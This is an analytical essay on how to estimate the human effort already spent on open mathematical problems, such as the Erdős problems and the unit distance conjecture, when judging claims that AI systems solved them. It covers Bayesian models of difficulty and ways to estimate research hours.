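# Measuring the human effort invested in a problem when assessing claims about AI capability

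## What does it mean to say that a problem resisted human effort?

Since late 2025, AI systems have solved mathematical problems that people had left unsolved, in one case for eighty years. Companies and journalists present these results as evidence of what the systems can do. The strength of that evidence depends on how much effort people had already put into the problem. Solving a problem that many specialists had worked on for years without success is a remarkable feat, but solving one from an old paper that almost nobody had read may show only that someone finally looked at it.

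Two problems settled in 2026 had received very different amounts of human effort. Both were posed by Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician who left thousands of problems in his papers and letters. In January, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to find a solution to Erdős problem 728, which few people had studied. The problem concerns factorials (n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, gives the question: how far can a + b exceed n if a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! exactly, under conditions that rule out trivial answers?

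On 20 May OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős made in 1946 and which specialists knew well. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat plane. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs grows only very slightly faster than n, but the model found arrangements in which the number grows faster than that.

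A newspaper could call both problems decades old and be right. Erdős died in 1996, so problem 728 was at least 29 years old.

### Five things in one phrase

"Unsolved for decades" runs together age, effort invested, difficulty, significance and the capability of the solver.

*Age* is the number of years since someone first posed the problem. Headlines probably use it because anyone can look it up, but it increases whether or not anyone is working on the problem. For problem 728, even the age is ambiguous. When Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced the result, he pointed out that Erdős had misstated the question. Users of the website that lists the problem had worked out what Erdős must have meant only a few months earlier. The version that GPT-5.2 Pro solved was therefore months old, although it came from a paper published decades ago.

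*Effort invested* is the working time that people have spent trying to solve the problem, in researcher-hours or researcher-years. Nobody has such a figure for either problem, but the unit distance problem has a record of partial results. Erdős showed that n points can have at most about n to the power 3/2 unit distances. Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter later lowered the exponent to 4/3, which is still the best upper bound, according to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Problem 728 has no comparable record. People found similar results with similar proofs, but Tao knew of no earlier solution, and he thought the problem's faulty statement was part of the reason.

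Hours alone can also mislead. Alon and colleagues write that perhaps most experts believed the unit distance conjecture, but it was false, so no amount of time spent trying to prove it could have produced a proof. The *effective effort* is the part of the working time spent on distinct approaches that could succeed, and for this conjecture it may have been much smaller than the total.

A problem's *difficulty* is how much work a suitably skilled solver would need. Nobody can tell this in advance just from looking at the problem. When good people have tried for a long time and failed, that is evidence that the problem is difficult. A lack of effort is weak evidence either way, because a problem no one has tried might take a weekend or stay out of reach for another century.

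*Significance* is how much a solution would matter to researchers. People easily confuse it with difficulty, and Erdős's prizes do not separate the two. He offered $10 or $25 for some problems and thousands of dollars for those he considered important or difficult. The unit distance result is significant regardless of how hard it was to find, because mathematicians used related techniques within days to solve other important problems.

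*Capability* is what a system can do under stated conditions of budget, tools and human help. People hope to learn this from results, but a single success shows it only for the conditions under which that success occurred, and outsiders often do not know those conditions. Tao (2026) complains in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that people announce successes and not failures, and frequently leave out the number of attempts, the computing power and the amount of human scaffolding.

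The usual inference from a problem's age to a system's capability has three steps: the problem is old, so many people must have tried it; they failed, so it must be hard; and it is hard, so the system that solved it must be very capable. The first step is the weakest. It holds fairly well for significant problems, since those attract people, but fails for an obscure question that no one had a reason to work on. All three steps look reasonable for the unit distance problem, subject to the doubt about effective effort, but the first step fails for problem 728.

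### Who decides that a problem is open

An *open problem* is one with no solution known to the people who keep track of such problems. Mathematics has no central register of them, so the record consists of whatever lists specialists maintain. UC San Diego's *About this Website* describes one such list, a collection of difficult problems in graph theory (the study of networks of points and links) that students of the mathematician Fan Chung began in 2010 under Erdős's name.

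The list that matters most for AI results is erdosproblems.com, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, started in 2023. An *Erdős problem* here means a question that Erdős posed or popularised and that Bloom lists on the site. Bloom meant the site for his own use, because he found it hard to keep track of which problems people had solved and which they had forgotten. Where Erdős had been ambiguous, Bloom decided which version of the question was most sensible. He suspected from the start that much of the list might not be hard and, according to Quanta Magazine, wondered whether modern techniques could clear up many of the more obscure problems and leave a core of interesting, difficult ones.

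Bloom explains in a disclaimer on the site that a problem's "open" status reflects only what he currently believes. He also warns on the FAQ page that the list is not up to date and that visitors should not assume a problem listed as "unsolved" is still unsolved.

In their part of Bubeck, Coester and colleagues' *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of case studies largely from OpenAI, the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke discuss open problems they went through with GPT-5. They write that "open" roughly indicates that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one. Such a search might take an afternoon, and it doesn't establish whether anyone ever tried to solve the problem.

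An "open" listing on the site is fairly weak even as a statement about the literature. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on problem 490 and recommended it to fellow students before finding that a 1976 paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős" had solved it. With GPT-5, he and Sellke located published solutions to ten problems that the site did not mark as solved. One of these, problem 1043, was posed in a 1958 paper and answered by Pommerenke in 1961. His answer was a brief side comment between two theorems, and even the mathematician who reviewed the paper for MathSciNet, the standard database of reviews, overlooked it. Going by the list alone, one would have said in 2025 that the problem had been open for 67 years, when it had been open for only three, from 1958 to 1961.

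Bloom, Tao and others have since begun to post their failed literature searches on the site. Sawhney and Sellke call such a report a "soft certificate" that a published solution is unlikely to exist. These reports make the label "open" more reliable, but it still describes only what people have published.

### Why the counts do not give the number solved

Bubeck and colleagues counted 685 open problems out of 1,105 on the list of Erdős problems on 31 October 2025. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, which the research institute Epoch AI published on 1 September 2026, gives 652 out of 1,217. The difference of 33 understates how many problems people and machines solved in those ten months, because the list grew by 112 problems and new open problems replaced many of the solved ones.

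The count of solved problems is no more reliable. It rose by 145, from 420 to 565, but Bloom adds some problems that already have a solution, occasionally moves one back to open, and marks a problem as solved when someone finds an old proof.

*Erdős problems in the AI era*, a website that compares successive snapshots of the database, makes it possible to follow these movements from September 2025 to 17 October 2026:

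| Change in the list | Problems |
|---|---|
| Open in the first snapshot | 640 |
| New problems that entered as open (by subtraction) | +176 |
| Solved problems that went back to open | +6 |
| Changes from open to solved | −177 |
| Open on 17 October 2026 | 645 |

The number of open problems rose by five overall, even though problems were marked as solved 177 times. Another 54 problems were already solved when they were added to the list.

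The 177 changes also do not amount to 177 new solutions. During 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, before the wave of AI attempts, 111 problems went from open to solved, and Quanta Magazine notes that mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. Scientific American, drawing on a web page that Tao started, reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to solved status since October 2025, mostly by searching the literature. Counting the problems that AI systems were the first to solve therefore requires checking each one.

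### Old problems that nobody tried

A problem with no published solution can still be easy. Terence Tao keeps a public record of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, and The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports his warnings about how to read it. He cautions that the hardest problems on the list are several orders of magnitude harder than the easiest, and that mathematicians have never looked closely at many of the easy ones. If an AI system solves a problem that had been open for fifty years, it is more likely that nobody had really tried to solve it than that it had "resisted all human efforts" for that long.

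An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so if the easiest problems on the list would take a suitable expert a week, problems three orders of magnitude harder would take about nineteen years. Tao gives no times, so these are only an illustration. His warning is the judgement of someone who knows the list well rather than a measurement.

Other people who know the problems agree with him. Epoch AI says that many of them never attracted much attention and were solved with modest effort by people or AI, while others became central to entire subfields. Noga Alon of Princeton estimates that he has solved a few dozen over his career, so quite a few were solvable once a strong specialist worked on them. When Epoch AI asked Bloom to pick the unsolved problems he considered both significant and difficult, he chose 68, about a tenth of those then open. Epoch AI acknowledges that the choice was subjective,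 and the other nine tenths are not necessarily easy. Still, the name "Erdős problem" is by itself little evidence of how hard a question is.

Some easy questions by Erdős went unanswered for decades despite his fame, partly because he wrote so much that people could miss a question rather than try it and fail. He published more than 1,500 papers. One of them, written with Graham, runs to 100 pages, lists a great many problems and has roughly 700 citations.

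### Formal proof

Correctness is now often the easiest thing to establish about a claimed solution. A *formal proof* spells out every step in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check it. Tao observes that once the check succeeds, readers no longer have to rely on the reputation or diligence of whoever produced the proof. This matters because some people who obtain proofs from AI systems cannot judge them. Price, for example, says he lacks the mathematics to verify his own results. Barreto used Aristotle, an AI tool from Harmonic, to produce a Lean proof for problem 728. By 17 October 2026, 313 of the 576 solved problems on the list had a solution in Lean.

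Lean checks a proof only against the statement that someone entered. A person still has to compare that statement with the question Erdős meant to ask, because if the two differ, the result is a correct proof of something else. Lean also cannot show whether a solution is new, or how many people had looked for one. The length of a formal proof is a poor guide to difficulty, too. According to Epoch AI, the unit distance proof took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it depends on a deep earlier theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's standard library.

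## What does past failure tell us about how hard a problem is?

People may have spent anything from an afternoon to several careers failing to solve an open problem. We can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in response to evidence, to work out how much a given amount of failed effort should change our view of the problem's difficulty. This requires a model of how effort leads to solutions.

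### A constant chance per hour

In the simplest model, every hour of work on a problem has the same small chance of producing the solution. For a problem with a difficulty of D hours, that chance is 1/D, and the solution takes D hours on average. The probability that E hours of work all fail is (1 − 1/D)^E, which is very close to exp(−E/D) when D is large. A problem with a difficulty of 100 hours therefore has a 61% chance of remaining unsolved after 50 hours of work, a 37% chance after 100 hours and less than a 1% chance after 500.

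To estimate how likely each difficulty is after E hours of work have failed to solve a problem, we start with how likely each seemed before anyone tried it. We then multiply each probability by the chance that a problem of that difficulty would still be unsolved after E hours, and rescale the results so they add up to 100%.

Suppose a problem seems equally likely at first to take 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 hours to solve. These numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation for a problem people have barely tried (5 hours) and one they have tried hard to solve (5,000 hours).

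| Difficulty | Before any effort | After 5 failed hours | After 5,000 failed hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 25% | 17% | 0% |
| 100 hours | 25% | 27% | 0% |
| 1,000 hours | 25% | 28% | 1% |
| 10,000 hours | 25% | 28% | 99% |
| Chance that 100 more hours solve it | 43% | 37% | 1.1% |

Five hours of failed work barely change the estimate of a problem's difficulty, while 5,000 hours leave only one plausible difficulty level. The bottom row shows that an AI system whose attempt is equivalent to 100 hours of human work would solve 37% of the barely tried problems and 1.1% of the heavily tried ones.

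The same arithmetic shows how strong the evidence of capability from a single success is. A weak system, equivalent to 10 hours of human work, would solve the barely tried problem 14% of the time, and a strong one, equivalent to 1,000 hours, would solve it 64% of the time. A success on that problem is therefore evidence for the strong system over the weak one, by about 5 to 1. On the heavily tried problem the chances are 0.11% and 10%, so the ratio is about 90 to 1.

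The 99% in the table depends on the list of difficulties stopping at 10,000 hours. If 100,000 hours had been a fifth equally likely possibility, its probability after 5,000 failed hours would be 61%, and the probability of 10,000 hours would drop to 39%. After a failure, we can rule out difficulties far below the effort spent, but we have little evidence for choosing between difficulties far above it.

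Failure also changes beliefs less when people expected it. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, illustrates this with a traveller who has seen ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. In the version of the model that Davidson mostly uses, an initial chance of 1/N per trial becomes 1/(N + n) after n failures. If the traveller initially put the chance of rain at 1 in 2 each day, the estimate drops to 1 in 12. An initial estimate of 1 in 50 drops only to 1 in 60. Similarly, a mathematician who already thinks a question is very hard learns little from hearing that a colleague failed to answer it in a week.

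### When the mix of problems changes

People often forecast AI progress by extending a series of success rates, which works only if the problems stay comparable. The problems on a list of open problems don't, because each one is removed when it is solved and the easy ones tend to be solved first.

On a long list of the barely tried problems from the example, the 100-hour system solves 37% in its first run. When the same system makes fresh attempts at the unsolved problems, it solves 14% of them, and in a third run it solves 9% of those still left. Someone who saw only these three rates might conclude that the system was getting worse. If a 300-hour system had replaced it after the first run, the new system would have solved 27% of the remaining problems, a lower success rate than its predecessor's 37% even though it was three times as capable.

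Real systems behave much like this when they make repeated attempts. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analysed many independent attempts by the Pythia language models at 128 mathematics problems with known answers. On each problem, the chance that every attempt had failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as expected if each attempt is equally likely to succeed. Averaged over all the problems, that chance fell far more slowly, roughly as k to the power −b after k attempts, where b is a constant. They prove that this happens when enough problems have a success chance close to zero. Such problems make up a growing share of the unsolved problems, so the average falls more slowly even though the chance of success on each problem stays the same.

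The available success rates for Erdős problems should be read with this in mind. In early 2026, The Decoder reported that 1 to 2% of the AI attempts in a database kept by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven had succeeded, mostly on easier problems. Later that year, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 problems that Bloom had picked for interest and difficulty. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 3%.

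A chart of those two figures would show almost no progress, even though the problems behind the second were much harder. Those problems were also the ones left after AI systems had solved some famous ones, including the unit distance conjecture, which would have been a natural choice for such a benchmark a year earlier. Budgets and human help also differed, so the figures cannot be used to calculate a rate of progress.

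The mix of unsolved problems keeps changing after a benchmark's release. By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026). The 51 left are probably harder on average, so a future model's score on them should not be compared with an older model's score on all 68. Newer models may also have seen published solutions in training. Epoch AI has a sensible remedy for this, which is to drop the problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. This also keeps the mix the same for every model.

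A single idea could also raise a model's score sharply. Seven of the 68 problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Adamczewski and Bloom admit that one new insight could conceivably answer all seven, though they would find that surprising. The model's score would then rise by ten percentage points.

### A fixed amount of work

In the constant-chance model, a lucky solver can finish a hard problem in the first hour. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a different model around 2014 in the post *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He wanted to help people choose between research projects when they could not estimate the resources required even to the nearest factor of ten. In his model, each problem has a fixed threshold D. Nothing happens until people have put D units of resources into the problem, and then they solve it completely,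 so the only uncertainty is the value of D.

He suggests treating D as roughly *log-uniform* over the plausible range, meaning it is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 hours as between 1,000 and 10,000. He considers this reasonable for someone who knows so little about the difficulty that they would give no tenfold range more than about a 30% chance of containing D. A log-uniform D satisfies this condition only if the plausible range spans a factor of at least 2,000 or so. The Erdős list might satisfy it, since Tao thinks its problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude.

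To derive the chance that further work succeeds, suppose people have spent E hours on a problem without solving it, and the largest plausible difficulty is Dmax.

- Failure so far means that D is greater than E, so D now lies somewhere between E and Dmax.
- On a logarithmic scale, that range has length ln(Dmax) − ln(E), which equals ln(Dmax/E).
- Raising total effort from E to kE covers a part of the range with length ln(kE) − ln(E), which equals ln k.
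- The chance of success is the part divided by the whole: ln k / ln(Dmax/E), as long as kE does not exceed Dmax.

With a Dmax of 10,000 hours, a system worth 100 hours has a 40% chance of solving a problem that people have worked on for 5 hours without success (k = 21), and a 2.9% chance if they have worked on it for 5,000 (k = 1.02). The constant-chance model gave 37% and 1.1%. If Dmax is a million hours, the chances fall to 25% and 0.4%. The chances depend on the assumptions, but under every version so far, the system is far more likely to solve the problem that people have barely tried.

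These are *logarithmic returns*: each doubling of the total effort adds the same amount to the chance of success, as judged before work begins. In a follow-up post, Cotton-Barratt considered a whole field of problems rather than just one. If a list of 400 problems had difficulties spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10 and 100,000 hours, raising the effort per problem from 10 hours to 100 would solve about 100 of them, and each further tenfold increase would solve about 100 more. So even if the number of problems newly solved each month stays steady, the effort behind it could be growing very rapidly.

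Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. After z units of failed effort, the chance that one more unit succeeds is α/z, where α is a constant. Schaeffer and colleagues' averages lead to nearly the same expression: after k failed attempts, the chance that the next one succeeds is about b/k. Davidson's 1/(N + n) also approaches 1/n as the number of failures grows. These models make different assumptions about how people or machines solve problems, but in all of them, over the long run, ten times as much failed effort cuts the chance of success per additional hour to about a tenth.

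The formula becomes far too optimistic as the hours already spent approach Dmax. If Dmax is a million hours, the formula gives doubling the effort a 7.5% chance of success after 100 failed hours, 15% after 10,000 and 100% after 500,000. The chance rises only because of the assumption that Dmax hours must be enough.

It also fails when people know something about what the work involves. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a task with a predictable part that takes 1,000 units, so nothing below 1,000 can succeed. Another task has a slow method that is certain to work at 100,000 units, which concentrates much of the probability at that point. Sometimes people can also see that they are nowhere near a solution. He notes that spending an extra $100 on fusion research today will not produce a working reactor today, whatever probability the formula gives.

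The essay *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* lists problems that nobody has a feasible plan to solve as another exception to arguments from logarithmic returns. Some of the most famous open conjectures may be problems of this kind. If so, more hours of the same kind of work might achieve almost nothing until someone finds a new idea.

### Studies that count years

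No study has fitted either model to records of the hours people spent on a large set of open problems, because such records barely exist. The closest research is on how many years conjectures stay open.

In December 2010, *New Scientist* published an estimate by Arbesman and Courtland that the P versus NP problem had about a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Arbesman and Courtland based their estimate on how long 18 mathematical problems had taken to solve, so their sample left out every problem that was still unsolved.

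Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, used Wikipedia's list of conjectures to estimate how long conjectures take to settle. They found usable dates for 144, of which 60 had been settled and 84 were still open. A constant rate of 0.01 a year fitted reasonably well, which implies an average wait of 100 years. They were cautious about this result because three other families of curve fitted about as well, and half a dozen solved conjectures lay well off the fitted line. They also suspected that the list lacked many conjectures that had taken between a few years and a few decades to settle, since only those that resist attack or matter to the history of mathematics become famous enough to be listed.

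Growth in the field also distorts the data. The number of new conjectures on the list rose by about 2% a year, so the list is weighted towards recent ones, and a conjecture posed in 1990 and solved by 2012 took at most 22 years. Waiting times among the solved conjectures therefore look shorter than they would if the number of new conjectures had stayed the same each year.

Hisano and Sornette nonetheless offered a best guess of a 41% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. They mention allowing for the growing number of mathematicians but don't show the calculation, and it's hard to see how they reached that figure. A constant rate of 0.01 a year gives 11% for the twelve years from 2012, and letting the rate grow by 2% a year raises that only to about 13%. The constant rate does give 41% counting from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, but that would ignore the four decades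 in which nobody solved it.

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a similar exercise by the research group AI Impacts, which collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. The group used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from survival statistics that counts a conjecture still open after 80 years as having lasted at least 80 years, instead of throwing it out. The estimated half-life was 117 years, meaning half the conjectures are still open 117 years after being posed. Davidson converts this into a chance of about 1 in 170 per year that an open conjecture is resolved. Hisano and Sornette's rate corresponds to a half-life of 69 years, so the two estimates differ by a factor of 1.7 even though both studies drew on Wikipedia.

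Bergal lists several reasons to doubt the half-life estimate. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make waits look too short, and especially hard conjectures may be more notable, which would make waits look too long. There are also few data points for the longest waits. Even if the two biases cancelled out, the half-life would apply to remembered, notable conjectures, and most problems on the Erdős list aren't that kind.

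### Why years are a poor stand-in for effort

The amount of work done in a year depends on how many people are working. If the number of mathematicians grew by 2% a year, roughly the rate Hisano and Sornette assume, their total working time in the fifty years to 2026 was about 4.6 times that in the fifty years to 1950.

The gap is much larger over longer periods. Davidson considers someone who believes that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, which would mean nearly 7,000 years of failure before AI research began in 1956. Weighted by world population, those years are equivalent to 168 years at the average population of 1956 to 2020.

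The unit used to count past failures can change a forecast. Davidson estimated the chance that by 2036 someone would build artificial general intelligence, software able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Counting failed calendar years gave him a central estimate of 4%. Counting increases in total researcher-years instead doubled the estimate to 8%, because the number of AI researchers had been growing unusually fast and the coming years would include more attempts.

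For judging a single problem, growth in the whole profession is probably a smaller difficulty than how unevenly mathematicians spread their attention. A population curve could correct for the growth, but not for the uneven attention. The unit distance conjecture and problem 728 show how uneven it can be.

Even the ages of problems are often missing or wrong. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, went through 32,944 mathematics preprints from March to August 2026 and found 717 named open problems in papers whose authors disclosed substantive use of AI. An AI model extracted the details from what the authors had written. It found a year of origin for only 329 of the problems, 92 of them from before 2000 and 36 from 2026.

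The oldest entry in Jin and colleagues' table of resolved problems is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, dated 1913 and marked as proved. Ramanujan conjectured it in 1913, but Trygve Nagell proved it in 1948. Anyone who relied on this entry would credit AI with solving a problem that had been open for 113 years. Jin and colleagues warn that their labels are not an independent check on whether a result is correct or new.

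### Difficulty depends on who is trying

Both models treat D as a property of the problem, but in practice it also depends on the solver. If a problem needs a technique from algebraic number theory, an expert in that field may solve it in a week, while someone who doesn't know the technique may never solve it. Five thousand hours of failed attempts by people who didn't know the technique are strong evidence that the problem is hard for people like them, but much weaker evidence that it is hard for a system trained on the literature of every field.

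A system that is "worth 100 hours" on one problem may not be worth that on another. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) discusses a hypothesis from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. If a trained mathematician needs an expected time f(n) to find a proof of length n, and an AI system needs g(n), the hypothesis is that g grows much faster than f. A system could then be far quicker than any person on problems with short proofs and still fall behind on those with long ones. If the hypothesis is right, we can't forecast how a system will do on a hard problem from its success on many easy ones, even if we measure the human effort perfectly.

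### Some problems have no solution

The models also rest on the assumption that any problem can be solved with enough work. Suppose the problem in the first example had a 5% chance of being impossible, with the other 95% shared equally among the four difficulties. The chance that it is impossible would rise to about 6% after 5 failed hours and to 26% after 5,000. An AI system's failure on a problem that people have already spent many hours trying to solve is therefore weak evidence against the system, because the problem may be impossible.

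Whether a problem is impossible depends on what the solver has to produce. Epoch AI's earlier benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, requires a concrete object that a program can check, such as a graph or an algorithm, and that object may not exist. Adamczewski and Bloom report that the benchmark's makers estimate 10 to 40% of its problems are unsolvable. In Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark, a model may prove or disprove a conjecture, so a false conjecture still has a solution.

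The remaining risk is that the standard axioms of mathematics do not settle the question. This may be true of the problem of how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, if the axioms determine it at all.

### Effective effort

For a well-known problem, the assumption most likely to be wrong is that each failed hour is as much evidence of difficulty as the one before. People who work on the same problem read the same papers and often start with the same idea. When the tenth person repeats what the first nine tried, their hours increase the total but add little evidence that the problem is hard.

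*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) presents an economic model of research in which a solver can think up new approaches at a cost and divides effort among them. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and the solver cannot tell which. Work on a valid approach succeeds at a constant rate, which is higher for easy problems, while work on a flawed approach never succeeds. Failure can therefore mean that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard. Wu shows that the best strategy is to alternate between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. If the solver knew the difficulty from the start, returning to an abandoned approach would never be worthwhile.

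A small calculation with the same quantities shows how much the distribution of effort matters. Suppose each approach has a 20% chance of being valid, and a valid approach takes 100 hours on average to solve the problem. If people spend 5,000 hours on a single approach, the problem has an 80% chance of remaining unsolved, because the approach is probably flawed and more work on it would not help. If they spend the same 5,000 hours on 20 independent approaches, with 250 hours on each, that chance falls to less than 2%.

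The E in exp(−E/D) should therefore be the effective effort, which leaves out time spent repeating an exhausted approach or pursuing one that could never have worked.

Suppose that 100 mathematicians each spend 50 hours on a problem and all try the same approach. The approach could have worked, but 50 hours are enough to exhaust it, so the total effort is 5,000 hours and the effective effort is 50. In the original example, a system whose work is equivalent to 100 hours of human effort would then have a 19% chance of solving the problem, rather than the 1.1% calculated from the total effort.

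A record of hours doesn't show how much effective effort went into a problem, because people usually learn which approaches could have succeeded only after someone has solved it. Until then, total working time gives an upper limit on effective effort, and published partial results help show how varied the attempts were. The same discount applies to the AI system's hours, because a system that has learned from the papers of people who failed, and begins where they began, may spend its hundred hours repeating their work.

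## How can the effort already spent on a problem be estimated?

To apply Bayes' rule to a problem that people have failed to solve, we need a value for E, the number of hours they have already spent on it. Mathematicians don't record these hours for open problems, so we have to estimate E from indirect evidence, such as publications, budgets, people's memories or the prizes on offer. The resulting estimates are crude, but they are good enough to detect huge differences in effort, which Adamczewski and Bloom point out exist among the Erdős problems.

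### Papers and partial results

The easiest evidence to collect is the literature on a problem. The calculation is:

hours = papers × authors per paper × hours per author

Publication rates give a rough estimate of the last factor. According to the American Mathematical Society's *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics* (2015), 70% of the 40 mathematicians who won Sloan Fellowships (an award for young researchers) in 2005–2006 had published an average of two or fewer articles a year over the previous five years. Suppose such a person does 1,000 hours of research a year, a guess that equals about half of a full-time job. Two articles a year works out at 500 hours per article for each author, so thirty papers with two authors each represent 30,000 hours. Most mathematicians probably publish less than award winners, so 500 hours may be too low.

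Deciding which papers to count is also hard. Székely's review of the combinatorics of unit distances has at least 47 references, but it also covers related questions, such as how to colour the plane. Thomas Bloom notes in Alon and colleagues that his site gives 14 references for the unit distance problem. He cites them to show how often Erdős returned to the problem, so they are a poor count of how often anyone tried to solve it.

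Counting only the papers that improved on the best known result underestimates the effort spent on a hard problem, because improvements stop long before the work does. The count is most misleading for the problems that people have worked on the longest. For the unit distance problem, it would suggest that work on the upper bound ended in 1984, since the exponent of 4/3 has stood since then, as Morrison notes in *Spencer-Szemerédi-Trotter unit-distance upper bound*. But several people later found simpler proofs of the same bound, and MathWorld cites a 2022 paper that improved the constant in front of it and a 2025 paper on small sets of points.

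### Specialists and their time

Another approach is to estimate how many people were in a position to work on the problem and how much of their time it took up:

hours = specialists × research hours per year × share of time × years

If a field had 200 specialists for 40 years, and each spent 1% of 1,000 research hours a year on the problem, the total would be 80,000 hours. These numbers are invented, but for a real field someone could check the number of specialists using conference programmes and author lists. The share of time they spent on the problem is much harder to estimate. Both 1% and 0.1% sound reasonable, but 0.1% would reduce the total to 8,000 hours.

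Knowing that a problem is well known isn't enough to estimate the effort spent on it, because everyone in a field may have thought about it while only a handful worked on it for months. Noga Alon believes that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry thought about the unit distance problem, and that many in other fields spent at least some time on it. But in Alon and colleagues, his co-author Timothy Gowers says he had thought about it "a small amount" and Jacob Tsimerman says he had worked on it briefly, while Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood say they had never come across it. The paper's nine authors are not a representative sample, because OpenAI approached at least one of them for his knowledge of number theory.

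The size of the field matters too. Another co-author, Daniel Litt, writes that his own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, has so few practitioners that arguably every problem in it has received too little attention. A question there could be important and well known yet have received few hours of work.

A headcount covers all the time people spent on the problem, whether or not they published anything. Adding it to the estimate from papers would count the published work twice, so the headcount should serve as a check on that estimate.

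### Research spending divided by wages

Economists who study technology can often estimate effort from budgets. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2017) divides spending on research and development by the average wage of high-skilled workers. The result is the *effective number of researchers*, meaning the number that the money could have hired.

A company that spends $30 million a year on research in a country where researchers earn $100,000 has 300 effective researchers, even if it employs only 150 people and spends half the money on equipment. The figure is therefore not a headcount, as the OECD explains. It also differs from effective effort in the sense used so far, because it includes the full cost of work on approaches that could never have succeeded. One advantage over a headcount is that it gives less weight to less talented researchers,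 provided that firms pay them less.

Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues found that the effective number of researchers behind this steady growth was 18 times as high in 2014 as in 1971.

That factor depends on which spending they include. In one version, they count only part of each firm's research budget, based on the share of its patents that concern semiconductors. For Intel, that share fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010. Counting this way lowers the factor from 18 to 8, while a broader count raises it to 26, so even with the accounts of about forty firms, reasonable definitions give answers that differ by a factor of three. Looking only at Intel, the most famous firm, gives 347, nearly twenty times the original 18, mainly because Intel was tiny in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research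 spending.

Researchers may also repeat each other's work. Economists sometimes allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power λ below 1. Bloom and colleagues try λ = 3/4 in an appendix, though they note that there is no consensus on the right value. With λ = 3/4, 18 times as many researchers count as only about 9 times as much effort (18^0.75 ≈ 8.7).

This method works best when a funder paid for a specific project. It is much less useful for a single mathematical problem, such as the unit distance problem, because universities pay mathematicians to teach and to work on whatever interests them, and don't budget for each problem separately. The salaries in a field give only an upper limit on the work its members did on any one question.

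### Asking people who tried

Interviews can uncover work that left no paper. Tsimerman, for example, followed a suggestion from Boris Alexeev and tried to construct a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture using number fields (systems of numbers that extend the fractions), but made no progress. Gowers says it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. A count of papers would not show either man's effort, or that of the two, only Tsimerman looked for a counterexample.

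One could estimate the total effort by asking a sample of specialists how long they spent on the problem and multiplying the average by the number of specialists. But a few people may have done most of the work, and a sample can miss them. Suppose 95 of 100 specialists spent 10 hours each and the other five spent 1,000 hours each, for a total of 5,950 hours. A random sample of ten would miss all five heavy workers 58% of the time and give an estimate of 1,000 hours, about a sixth of the true total. It would help to ask everyone in the sample who they think worked on the problem longest, and to interview those people as well.

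Memory is another source of error. "Briefly" and "a small amount" could mean two hours or two weeks, and people may not remember a failed attempt from twenty years ago. Knowing the solution can also change how people judge the work. Wood believes that a group with the expertise of the paper's authors would have found the counterexample if someone had assembled it a month earlier and asked it to look. She may be right, but she formed that view after reading the AI system's proof, and Tsimerman warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious. Interviews are therefore more reliable before anyone has solved the problem. Epoch AI collects some of this information in advance. According to its *About FrontierMath*, even the lowest tier of its benchmark of open problems requires that at least two independent teams have worked on the problem.

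### Forum threads and workshop lists

Dated records don't depend on memory, but they show when something happened better than how much work it took. Quanta Magazine reports that Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company, left the first comment on the page for Erdős problem 1102 in October 2025 and posted progress in early November. The thread shows that he worked on the problem for some weeks, but not how many evenings he spent on it.

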